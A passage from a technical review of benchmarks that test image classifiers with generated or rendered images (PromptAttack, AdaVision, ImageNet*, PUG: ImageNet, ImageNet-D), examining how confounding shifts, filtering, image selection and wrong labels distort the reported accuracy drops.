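PromptAttack searches only attributes that somebody has listed, but the method of Wiles and colleagues needs no list. It generates many images of a class from a simple prompt, collects the ones that the classifier gets wrong, and uses a captioning model to describe them. It then uses each caption as a new prompt to see whether the error rate rises. For example, adding "it is on a flower" to a prompt for a fly raised a ResNet-50's error rate from 0.48% to 4.11%. The rate of "bee" predictions rose about 500-fold, from 0.0014% to 0.72%. In a small check with 30 photographs per search from Google Images, the number of flies classified as bees rose from zero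 to two when the flies were on flowers, and the number of crayfish classified as chain-link fences rose from zero to four when the crayfish were in nets.

The weakness of this approach is that it can only describe errors that appear among the first images. For Persian cats misclassified as snow leopards, the search found that a green background raised the error rate to 0.0032%. Wiles and colleagues then tried snow themselves and got a rate of 0.016%, five times as high. As the car experiment showed, simple prompts almost never produce some combinations.

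*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool in which a person directs the search and the test images are real photographs. The user types a description, CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, and the user marks some of the classifier's answers as right or wrong. In the next round, AdaVision retrieves images similar to the failures, and GPT-3 suggests new descriptions to try. In a study with 40 participants, people found almost twice as many failures with these adaptive features as without them.

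The failures also occurred on new photographs. A very large ViT misclassified 28.5% of new images matching the users' descriptions, compared with 7% to 9% for descriptions from an automatic method that groups a classifier's errors on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the ViT on 600 of the images raised its accuracy on new examples of the same subgroups from 72.6% to 91.2%, without lowering its accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary photographs of the same objects raised accuracy on the subgroups only to 82.5%.

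AdaVision avoids out-of-class images by having a person check them, which takes time for every classifier. Gao and colleagues also note that CLIP retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex. CLIP retrieval is therefore least suitable for the combinations of several attributes that PromptAttack is designed to test.

### Newer methods

By 2025, language models were doing part of the work of AdaVision's users. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that forms a hypothesis about a classifier, generates or edits images to test it, and starts again if the results don't fit the hypothesis. They evaluated the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach. The agent also found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise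 teachers. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) use language models to rewrite a prompt repeatedly so that the generated image scores higher for a given class. The resulting words show what the classifier associates with that class, and the method needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, search for rare combinations by changing a prompt one step at a time. At each step, a language model proposes ten changes, such as a new background or an extra object. An object detector discards generated images in which it can't find the original object. The method then keeps the change that causes the highest loss in a surrogate model and repeats the process. Average accuracy over four ImageNet classifiers was 77.0% after one change, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after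 three, although another experiment with apparently the same settings gave 31.6% after three. Images generated from simple, unchanged prompts lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so the artificial look of the images is not the main cause of the drop.

Wrong labels may be responsible for part of the drop. Seven people checked 699 images and found 79 that the detector had accepted even though they did not show the object. The reported precision was 84%, so about one in six accepted images was out-of-class. Choosing the image with the highest loss makes this worse, because a classifier that correctly assigns "dragonfly" a low probability will have a high loss on an image wrongly labelled "dragonfly". If five images pass the detector and each has a 16% chance of being out-of-class, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them is, and the surrogate will tend to select it. PromptAttack is less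 affected by such images because it uses a median rather than searching for the single hardest image.

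## Changing one factor at a time: ImageNet* and PUG: ImageNet

ImageNet* and PUG: ImageNet are test sets designed to vary one property of an image at a time, such as the background or the lighting, and keep everything else the same. They are meant to measure the effect of each property on its own, whereas PromptAttack searches for combinations of properties that cause errors. The images in ImageNet* come from Stable Diffusion, and those in PUG: ImageNet come from a graphics engine. The main difficulty with both methods is changing only the intended property.

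### Learning a new word for each class

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe confounding shift, a common problem with test images from the web or an image generator. For the prompt "a photo of a plate with utensils", Bing and Stable Diffusion return nearly all empty plates, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. If a classifier does worse on these pictures, the cause could be the missing food rather than the utensils.

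Their remedy is Textual Inversion, an existing method for teaching a diffusion model a new word. The model turns each word of a prompt into a vector before using it. Textual Inversion adds an invented word, written S_c for class c, and searches for the vector that best captures the training images of that class:

1. Take an ImageNet training image of class c and add random noise to it.
2. Give the noisy image to the diffusion model, with a prompt such as "a photo of a S_c", and have the model predict the noise.
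3. Adjust the vector for S_c so that the prediction improves, and repeat with other images and other amounts of noise.

In symbols, the method looks for

v_c = arg min over v of the mean of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, v)‖²

where ε is the added noise, x_t is the image after adding it, t is the noise level, and ε̂ is the model's prediction when S_c has the vector v. Developers train diffusion models with the same loss, but here only the new vector changes. The network's weights stay fixed, so it can still draw grass, snow and everything else it could draw before.

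Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 of these steps for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They could then use the learned words in prompts such as "a photo of a S_dog on the beach". The learned words capture details that a class name doesn't specify, such as the subspecies of a wolf or the columns of an arch bridge. They also capture what usually appears with the object, such as the food on a plate.

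Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the same method for *CNS-Bench*, a test with shifts of graded strength, and measured how much it helps. For 100 randomly chosen classes, they compared images made with the learned words and images made with ordinary class names. The learned words reduced the images' distance from ImageNet, measured by FID, from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%. So the ordinary names had caused about 6 points of error unrelated to the shifts being studied. They warn that some confounding remains because the generator has its own biases.

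### Filtering the images with CLIP

Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out the object or the requested change, so Vendrow and colleagues filter the images with CLIP. They compare each image with two captions, one for the class ("a photo of a dog") and one for the shift ("a photo on the beach"), and discard it if its similarity to either caption is too low.

For the class caption, they set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the similarities for real validation images of that class, so the filter rejects a fifth of those real images but accepts 92.6% of the generated images without any shift. The generated images therefore match their captions better than real photographs do, which fits the suspicion of Wiles and colleagues that generators produce typical, easy examples.

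To set the similarity threshold for the shift caption, they looked at a few images at each of several similarity levels and chose the lowest level where every image showed the shift. The share of images that pass both filters varies widely.

| Prompt | Images kept |
|---|---|
| No shift | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In studio lighting | 66.6% |
| At night | 61.1% |
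| In the rain | 48.3% |
| Orange in colour | 41.0% |
| As an embroidery | 33.0% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

Five crowd workers looked at each grid of 48 images and picked out those that showed a given class or shift. They found the right object more often in ImageNet* images than in images from Bing or from a CLIP search of LAION-5B. They also found the right shift more often in ImageNet* images than in Bing images, but ImageNet* and LAION images did about equally well. Filtering improved both scores.

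A filter can also discard valid images because they are hard to classify. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a set of generated images by hand and found that a filter using only CLIP's text similarity removed 90% of the out-of-class images, but also 36% of the valid ones. With that filter, a ResNet-50 appeared to lose less accuracy under the shifts than it did on the hand-labelled set. For example, suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 valid images right, and the filter removes 36 of the 100, including 21 of the 30 that the classifier got wrong. The classifier's accuracy then rises from 70% to 86% (55 of 64).

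ImageNet* uses different thresholds, so these error rates don't apply to it exactly. But the bias is probably in the same direction, especially for shifts such as "with a person", where the filter removes 70% of the images. A large person in the picture could lower the similarity to "a photo of a plate" even when the plate is easy to see.

### The plate in the grass

Vendrow and colleagues use one example to show how badly a confounding shift can mislead. They tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on generated plates.

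| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a plate in the grass" | 2% |
| ImageNet*, plates without a shift | 90% |
| ImageNet*, plates in the grass | 75% |
| ImageNet*, empty plates | 6% |

In the ImageNet* images, grass lowers accuracy by 15 points when the plates still have food on them, while removing the food lowers it by 84 points. Someone who had only the Stable Diffusion images would conclude that grass makes the classifier fail almost completely, but nearly all the plates in those images are empty, with or without grass in the prompt.

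To check their explanation further, the researchers photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The ResNet-50's predictions for these photographs supported it. These few pictures are a demonstration rather than a measurement, but they matter because both the 75% and the 6% come from generated images.

The 2% reflected a real weakness, since the classifier does fail on empty plates, a subpopulation that occurs whenever someone sets a table. The Stable Diffusion images revealed this failure but suggested the wrong cause, so a developer who responded by collecting photographs of picnics would have fixed little.

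ImageNet* images of a plate with blueberries also lowered accuracy a lot, so the classifier seems to depend on the kinds of meal that ImageNet plates usually hold rather than on food in general. Similarly, its accuracy on stages dropped sharply when the images had no audience.

A simple control would have exposed the confounding without any learned words. Accuracy on Stable Diffusion's images of plates was low whatever shift the prompt named, so comparing its plates with and without grass would have shown that grass wasn't the main problem. This comparison couldn't have measured the effect of grass, though, because accuracy that was already near zero could hardly fall further. ImageNet* has the advantage that accuracy on its unshifted images is high.

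The example is also extreme. Across the 100 classes Dünkel and colleagues tested, learned words raised accuracy by 6 points on average. Most class names evidently give usable images, but a tester can't know in advance which ones don't.

### Twenty-three shifts

The full benchmark covers seven backgrounds, two kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, five colours, two added objects (a person and a flower) and three artistic styles. The researchers appear to have generated 50,000 images for each shift, or 50 per class. They count a class only if at least five of its images pass the filter, and they compare its shifted images with unshifted images of the same class. This keeps the comparison fair within each shift, but different shifts can include different classes, so small differences between the results for two shifts mean little.

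They describe each shift by two numbers. Let Bₘ be the accuracy of model m on the unshifted images and Sₘ its accuracy on the shifted ones.

- The severity is the mean of Bₘ − Sₘ over all the models.
- The slope is the value of b in the line Sₘ ≈ a + b × Bₘ that fits the models best.

Two shifts can be equally severe but have different slopes. In a made-up example, a weak model has 70% accuracy on unshifted images and a strong one has 90%, a lead of 20 points. If they score 48% and 72% on objects in water, the average drop is 20 points and the strong model's lead grows to 24 points, so the slope is 1.2. If they score 54% and 66% in studio lighting, the average drop is the same, but the lead shrinks to 12 points and the slope is 0.6.

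Vendrow and colleagues found this pattern for those two shifts, which were about equally severe. Lighting shifts in general had lower slopes than background shifts, with colour changes in between. Pencil sketches and embroideries were far from all the other shifts on both measures. So a developer who switches to a model with higher ImageNet accuracy can expect a good part of the gain to carry over to new backgrounds, but less to new lighting.

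They don't explain why. One possibility is that ImageNet photographs of a class have many different backgrounds but are mostly well lit. Better training could then teach a model to ignore backgrounds, but the data would contain few examples of unusual light to learn from. Nobody has tested this on the benchmark, for example by adding badly lit photographs to the training data and measuring the slope again.

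The images could also lower the slope. If no model can recognise a fraction u of the shifted images, because the object is missing or invisible, the slope shrinks to (1 − u) times its value on the rest. With u = 20%, a slope of 1.0 becomes 0.8. The filter keeps 61% to 90% of lighting images and 60% to 80% of background images, so its results don't suggest that this problem is worse for lighting. But CLIP may not reliably detect what is visible at night.

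This explanation is more plausible for colours. A Granny Smith is a green apple and has its own ImageNet class, so a red one is arguably mislabelled. The same is true of many birds that people identify by colour. Improving the classifier will not help with images like these.

### PUG: ImageNet

A graphics engine gives much tighter control over an image than a prompt does. Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) used Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, to render several sets of images called *PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics). One of the sets, PUG: ImageNet, has 88,328 images of 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes. The engine places a chosen model in the scene, so the label doesn't depend on whether a generator followed a prompt.

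Each 3D model appears in 122 images:

- 64 with different backgrounds, from a museum to the ocean floor
- 18 with the object rotated, and 18 with the camera rotated
- 9 with different surface textures, such as grass or plain red
- 7 with different lights
- 6 with different sizes

PUG: ImageNet changes only one of these factors at a time and keeps the others at their default values, because rendering every combination would take more than 7 million images per model. It therefore can't reveal errors that need several unusual properties at once, like those that PromptAttack found on minivans.

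The table gives accuracy for some of the models in the original study. "Turned" means rotated about the vertical axis, as on a turntable, and "rolled" means tipped over sideways. Swin is a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image instead of across the whole image.

| Model | ImageNet | Background | Lighting | Size | Turned | Rolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
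| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 29.5% | 13.6% | 35.7% | 38.0% | 22.9% |
| ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3% | 26.6% | 4.1% | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.5% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 34.6% | 8.9% | 46.4% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 42.0% | 19.1% | 52.9% | 56.9% | 34.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million pairs | 72.8% | 33.0% | 4.3% | 50.6% | 51.8% | 26.4% |

ViT-Base is slightly better than Swin on ImageNet but worse on every factor, by 15 points on both backgrounds and lighting. Even ResNet-50, a much older design, beats ViT-Base on backgrounds and lighting. (The paper's main text calls the ViT-Base model a ViT-B/32, but the appendix gives a patch width of 16 pixels.)

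Those comparisons between models are informative because every model was tested on the same images. The low scores are much harder to interpret in absolute terms. ViT-Base's 58-point drop, from 84.3% to 26.6%, can't be attributed to new backgrounds alone, because the images also changed from photographs to renderings. Isolating the effect of the background would require each model's accuracy on the default images, with a plain background, an upright object and ordinary light, but that figure is missing.

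### Can anyone recognise the objects in the lighting test?

The lighting scores are the lowest in the table, perhaps partly because the background changed along with the light. For most factors, the objects stand on a bare salt flat, the simplest of the 64 backgrounds. For the lighting images, Bordes and colleagues moved them to an opera house.

The seven lights also differ in colour rather than strength. One is white, and the others are pure blue, green, red, cyan, magenta and yellow. Pure blue light contains no red or green, so a red object reflects almost none of it and looks nearly black. ViT-Base's 4.1% average doesn't show how much of its failure was due to coloured light. It could have recognised about 29% of the images in white light, in line with its 26.6% across backgrounds, and none in coloured light. It could also have failed about equally under all seven lights, in which case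 the opera house would be a large part of the problem.

Without human scores for the same images, we can't tell how much of ViT-Base's low score of 4.1% is due to a weakness in the model. If people recognised 95% of the objects, the weakness would be serious, but if they recognised only 20%, most of the images would be useless as a test. Swin's 19.1% shows that some of the objects are recognisable and that ViT-Base misses objects a similar network can identify. Swin's score is only a lower limit on the share of objects that are recognisable.

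The other columns have a milder version of this problem. Bordes and colleagues did not filter out images where something hides the object, and they note that the quality of the 3D models varies a lot. Some class names, such as "cat" and "frog", cover several ImageNet classes, so the score depends on which answers count as correct.

### How much of the drop comes from rendering?

Bordes and colleagues tried to answer this question with a ResNet-101. It never recognised the object in three of the 151 classes (submarines, shirts and loupes), but it recognised every other class in at least one image. They reason that if a network gets a class right once, its failures on the same objects probably come from the changes in factors, not from the rendering.

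However, one success is weak evidence. The ResNet-101 scored 0.31% on locomotives, equivalent to one image in 320, and random guessing among 1,000 classes would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 320 tries. The differences between classes support the opposite conclusion. Every class went through the same changes, yet accuracy was 100% for soccer balls and 96% for pineapples, but 5% for wolves and 2% for pianos. Accuracy must therefore depend heavily on the object and how well the 3D model represents it.

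The highest accuracy by any model on any factor in the study is 56.9%, for Swin on objects turned about the vertical axis. Some of these changes are mild, and one of the six angles is zero, which leaves the object in its default position. If models recognised nearly all the default images, at least some of the factor scores would probably be higher. Rendering and poor matches between objects and labels probably account for a large share of the errors, though that share can't be estimated from the published figures.

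Another dataset from the same paper, PUG: Animals, uses rendered images for both training and testing, which removes the difference between photographs and rendered images. Its 215,040 images cover every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds correctly classified more than 99% of its training images and about 80% of the images with the other 14 backgrounds. New backgrounds therefore cause errors even when the training and test images are all rendered. The drop of about 20 points is smaller than the 52-point gap between the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's scores on ImageNet and on PUG: ImageNet backgrounds. However, the animal test is easier in one way, because the network had seen the same 3D animals in training.

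A model's advantage on rendered changes of pose or size also doesn't necessarily carry over to photographs with unusual poses or sizes. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared ConvNeXt with a ViT-B/16 of similar size. The supervised versions both scored 85.5% on ImageNet, and the CLIP versions scored 66.3% and 67.0%. In both pairs, ConvNeXt did better on almost every factor of PUG: ImageNet. But the models had similar error rates on most properties in ImageNet-X, in which people labelled ordinary ImageNet photographs with 16 properties such as pose, style and darkness.

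### Does ImageNet accuracy predict the scores?

For each factor, Bordes and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' ImageNet accuracy and their accuracy on PUG: ImageNet. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The correlation was 0.61 for rolling the camera (p = 0.08), 0.53 for lighting (p = 0.14), 0.43 for backgrounds (p = 0.25) and −0.10 for textures (p = 0.81). They conclude that PUG: ImageNet provides information that ImageNet doesn't.

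It does add information, as the comparison between ViT-Base and Swin shows. But the lack of significance is weak evidence about whether a relationship exists. The published p-values correspond to a test on only nine models, where a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. Such a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time. For backgrounds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.85, which is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

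The choice of models adds to the uncertainty. CLIP models have low ImageNet scores partly because they were not trained on its 1,000 classes, and most of the other models score within a few points of one another. A sweep over dozens of models trained in the same way would be a better test. Vendrow and colleagues studied a larger range of models, so they could fit a line for each of their 23 shifts and compare the slopes.

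### Objects in unusual poses

The effect of pose is clearer than that of lighting, because the images for different rotations all have the same background, light and objects. ViT-Base recognised 38.0% of objects turned about the vertical axis and 20.5% of objects rolled sideways, while Swin recognised 56.9% and 34.2%. Both sets of images are equally artificial, so rendering can't easily explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from the default position, which is among the turned images but not the rolled ones.

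Two other studies of pose have the controls that PUG: ImageNet lacks. Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, rendered 17 objects at many angles. They kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when within 10 degrees of upright, so poor 3D models couldn't cause the errors. They also compared each network's accuracy on rotated objects with its accuracy on the upright ones, rendered in the same way.

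All 38 networks did worse on the rotated objects, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 points and an average of 29.5. Accuracy was lowest when the objects were at 90 degrees to their usual position. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet lost the least, and the best was an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, trained on 300 million images. These drops are serious but much smaller than the difference between a typical ImageNet score and a typical PUG: ImageNet score.

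Abbas and Deny also changed the size and the rotation together. For most of the networks, a simple rule predicted the result well:

P(correct when rotated and resized) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when resized)

If the two accuracies multiply, a network that is right 75% of the time after rotation and 80% after resizing would be right about 60% of the time after both. Tests of one factor at a time would be enough to predict accuracy on combinations if this rule always held. But it failed in the minivan experiment by Metzen and colleagues, where properties that were harmless one at a time caused many errors together.

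The effect of pose was smaller on real photographs. The researchers took about 10,000 images from a dataset in which people filmed household objects while walking around them. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten classes. The researchers suggest that someone walking around an object rarely sees it from the strangest angles, such as directly below. A rendered test can measure how a network handles those views without indicating how often they will occur.

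Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) then added the missing human scores in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds and had 24 people and a range of models choose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
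| People, image shown for 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Given enough time, people recognised nearly every rotated object, so the images contained the information needed to identify the objects. The classifiers recognised nearly every upright object, so the rendering didn't cause their errors on the rotated ones. That leaves rotation as the cause, a conclusion that the PUG: ImageNet scores alone don't support.

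The size of the gap between people and classifiers depends partly on how the researchers selected the images. They included 45 rotated images because their surrogate model, an EfficientNet, had misclassified them. The other classifiers averaged 54.2% on these images and 80.0% on the 51 rotated images that the EfficientNet had classified correctly. People scored close to 100% on both sets. Without the images chosen for their difficulty, the gap is nearer to 20 points than to 32.

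Gemini's result shows that some 2024 models could solve the task almost as well as people. GPT-4o also did clearly better than the classifiers, but the two Claude models did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 62.5% on the rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the better models may compare each of the two names with the picture, as a person would. An ordinary classifier can't do this, because it produces the same scores whatever the options are. Different training data could also explain Gemini's advantage, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

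## Generated images chosen because models fail on them: ImageNet-D

ImageNet-D is a test set of 4,835 images from Stable Diffusion, each showing an everyday object with an unusual background, texture or material. It includes only images that four existing models all misclassified. Ollikka and colleagues chose some of their rotated objects in a similar way, but in ImageNet-D this selection applies to every image and largely determines how models score.

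### Making and filtering the images

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) started *ImageNet-D* with the 113 object classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes ObjectNet as about 50,000 real photographs of objects in unusual poses, at varied camera angles and against diverse backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues paired each class with 547 properties from Broden, a collection of images labelled by scene, texture and material.

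| Property | Number | Example prompt | Images in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 573 |

This gives 61,811 combinations of class and property. The prompts use ordinary class names, so the images may also have confounding shifts like the empty plates that Vendrow and colleagues found.

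The researchers then ran four surrogate models on the images. Three were versions of OpenAI's CLIP: ViT-L/14, the same network for larger images, and a ResNet-50. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues call an image that several models misclassify a *shared failure*, and they kept only the images that all four surrogates misclassified.

Graduate students checked the images first, because the image generator had caused some of the failures. According to the supplement to *ImageNet-D* (2024), ten crowd workers then assessed the label of each image, saying whether they could recognise the object it named and whether the object in the picture could be used as one. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed control questions, for example by accepting a ladle as a chair. The remaining 679 workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement on the images sampled.

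The paper doesn't define "agreement". If it means that 9% of the labels are wrong, the lowest scores would barely change, since a model with 12.0% accuracy on all the images would have at most 13.2% on the correctly labelled ones. The question about use is a bigger concern, because people might accept an object that looks like a mixing bowl as a ladle if somebody could serve soup with it. The benchmark would then mark "mixing bowl" as wrong, even though it would be a reasonable answer.

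### Results from 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows some of the classifiers.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D | Backgrounds only | Materials only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.77% | 27.19% | 10.28% | 9.80% | 12.39% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 32.34% | 12.64% | 12.38% | 13.44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 34.79% | 12.0% | 10.49% | 17.63% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67% | 32.70% | 9.27% | 7.68% | 15.53% |
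| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 54.87% | 21.9% | 20.64% | 29.32% |

The errors are often obviously related to the setting. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified a bench by a swimming pool as swimming trunks and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. Other errors involve objects of similar shape or use, such as a painted ladle classified as a mixing bowl.

The researchers also used ImageNet-D images as queries and had CLIP retrieve the most similar ImageNet photographs. Some of the results shared the query's background. Others showed an object that usually occurs in that background instead of the query's object. This suggests that the background influences the image's vector itself, so the problem isn't only CLIP's comparison with the class names. However, these are only examples, and the query images were in the test set because CLIP had already misclassified them, so they illustrate how CLIP fails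 but don't measure how often.

### The same kinds of image before selection

Before selecting the hard images, Zhang and colleagues measured CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on all the images they had generated. It was 95.79% for backgrounds, 94.02% for textures and 93.75% for materials. The same model scored 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. Strange backgrounds, textures and materials therefore rarely caused errors, and some of the errors that did occur were probably due to the generator rendering the object incorrectly.

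CLIP ViT-L/14 must score 0% on ImageNet-D, because the set contains only images that it misclassified. It misclassified 4.2% of the background images in the original pool, so at most 4.2% of them could enter the final set. For textures and materials, the limit is about 6%. The true shares are lower, because three other models also had to misclassify each image and people then removed more images.

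### Why 12% is not a failure rate

A score on ImageNet-D is a conditional accuracy: the share of images a model gets right among those that all four surrogates got wrong and people then accepted. If q is the share of the original pool that ends up in the test set, then

A_pool = q × A_selected + (1 − q) × A_rest

where A_selected is the accuracy on the selected images and A_rest the accuracy on all the others. Take ViT-B/16's 12% and let q be 4%. If the model recognised 90% of the other images, its accuracy on the whole pool would be 0.04 × 12% + 0.96 × 90% = 86.9%. If it recognised 60% of them, the answer would be 58.1%. The 12% contributes only half a percentage point in either case.

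The paper doesn't report accuracy on the whole pool for ViT-B/16 or the other classifiers in the table. Its results show that ViT-B/16 fails on most of the images that four other models misclassified, but without the whole-pool figures we can't tell how often a ViT fails on a backpack in a wheat field.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their selection rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs and called the result ImageNet (Failure). This works as a control, although they ran the experiment for another reason. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on ImageNet (Failure), lower than on ImageNet-D. Selection alone, without generated images or unusual materials, can thus lower this model's accuracy from 68% to 11%.

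### Selection also collects wrong labels

A rule that keeps images several models all misclassify tends to keep mislabelled images, because a model that classifies such an image correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect by applying ImageNet-D's four-model rule to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which two other teams had relabelled by hand.

The rule kept 10.8% of the photographs. Of those, 41.4% had a wrong label according to the newer relabelling, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. The rule therefore kept about 40% of the mislabelled photographs and 7% of the correctly labelled ones.

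Guo found that each time a stricter selection rule halved the share of surviving photographs, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. When the rule kept only photographs that all 66 classifiers failed on, 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled.

Out-of-class generated images would have the same effect. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 images don't show the intended object, and that the surrogates all fail on 90% of these but on only 2% of the valid images. The rule would keep 1,800 invalid images and 1,960 valid ones, so almost half of the test set would be invalid even though 98% of the generated images were valid.

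ImageNet-D's human check avoids at least part of this problem, and the 41.4% is not ImageNet-D's error rate. Guo did not relabel the released images and says the experiment can't measure their quality. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many images the students removed, so it's hard to judge how much needed correcting.

The results of such checks varied between two older test sets that Guo examined. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong and people then selected by hand. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample of 200 images, no more than in ImageNet itself, but couldn't decide on 60 of them. ImageNet-Hard contains images that a CLIP model got wrong in all 324 crops. Although 2,280 doubtful images were removed, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet still have no correct label. ImageNet-D's checking procedure looks more thorough than a quick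 inspection, but only an independent relabelling would show whether its labels are closer in accuracy to ImageNet-A's or ImageNet-Hard's.

### Which answers could the models choose from?

Accuracy also depends on the list of possible answers. It will usually be higher when a model chooses from 113 names than from 1,000, but Zhang and colleagues don't state which list each score uses. The project's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-D* page, list separate scripts for ImageNet classifiers and CLIP but don't specify which list each one uses either.

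CLIP scores 74.64% on ImageNet, close to the 74.8% that *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) reports for a large CLIP model, which suggests the usual test with 1,000 classes. On the generated images, CLIP was probably choosing between only the 113 shared classes, because one of its wrong answers was "Mixing/salad bowl", ObjectNet's name for a class that ImageNet calls "mixing bowl". If so, the shorter list explains part of its 20-point advantage on the unselected images. ObjectNet may be the fairer comparison, since it has the same 113 classes, but its photographs are deliberately difficult.

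The ImageNet scores of the ImageNet-trained classifiers are more puzzling. ResNet-18 scores 57.15% in this study, while its standard version usually scores about 70%, and VGG19 scores 62.77% instead of about 72%. These low scores would make sense if Zhang and colleagues tested the classifiers only on photographs of the 113 shared classes, many of which are household objects that often appear together. In that case, CLIP's ImageNet score may come from the same photographs, and its match with the usual figure would be a coincidence.

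None of this could raise 12% to a high score. But the published drops, such as 60 points for ViT-B/16, may combine the effects of choosing images that models fail on, using generated images, and using different lists of answers.

### Comparing models on ImageNet-D

Three of the four surrogates are OpenAI CLIP models, which should put other OpenAI CLIP models at a disadvantage. Yet CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9%, compared with 12.0% for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16. It also led by 20 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs were not chosen because models failed on them, so CLIP's advantage on these classes is probably real. The size of that advantage on ImageNet-D is uncertain, because the surrogates put CLIP at a disadvantage, while a shorter list of possible answers would help it.

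The 17 ImageNet-trained models differed little, scoring between 7.4% and 14.4%. The best was a ResNet-152. The three ViTs did better on textures and materials than on backgrounds, whereas ResNet-101 scored nearly the same on all three. This does not necessarily show that ViTs depend more on the background, because the only surrogate trained in the ordinary way was a ResNet-50, and using it to choose images could lower other ResNets' scores by different amounts in each part of the test.

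Zhang and colleagues gave the multimodal chat models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 a much easier test. Each image came with two possible answers, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had scored as most likely, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Materials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 49.65% | 36.28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08% | 71.95% | 67.08% |
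| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 85.83% | 64.76% | 54.11% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% | 72.50% |

LLaVA's 49.65% and CLIP ViT-B/16's 21.9% can't be compared directly. LLaVA's score is no better than guessing between two options, while CLIP's is far above chance whether it had 113 or 1,000 options. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that weak wrong options inflate multimodal models' scores in general. Here the wrong option was strong, at least for models that process images as CLIP does. CLIP ViT-L/14 would score 0% even with only the two options, since it ranked the wrong one higher every time.

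This may explain why LLaVA did worse than chance on materials. The LLaVA models process images with CLIP ViT-L/14 encoders, and two versions of that encoder were surrogates. MiniGPT-4 uses a different encoder and did much better than the first LLaVA. But LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder was one of the surrogates, matched MiniGPT-4, so a chat model can recover some of the information that CLIP misses when it compares images with class names.

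The prompt printed in the paper lists the correct answer first, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling the answers. If the correct answer always came first, a model that tends to pick the first option would have scored higher because of it.

Multimodal models don't necessarily beat CLIP, even when given the full list of classes. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* reports that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4V scored 60.6% on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes in its prompt, 14 points below the large CLIP model.

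### The case for selecting failures

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good test set should be hard for models that don't exist yet. Images can only be selected using existing models, but they will stay difficult if future models fail on the same ones. The researchers call shared failures *transferable* if models that weren't used to select the images also score low on them.

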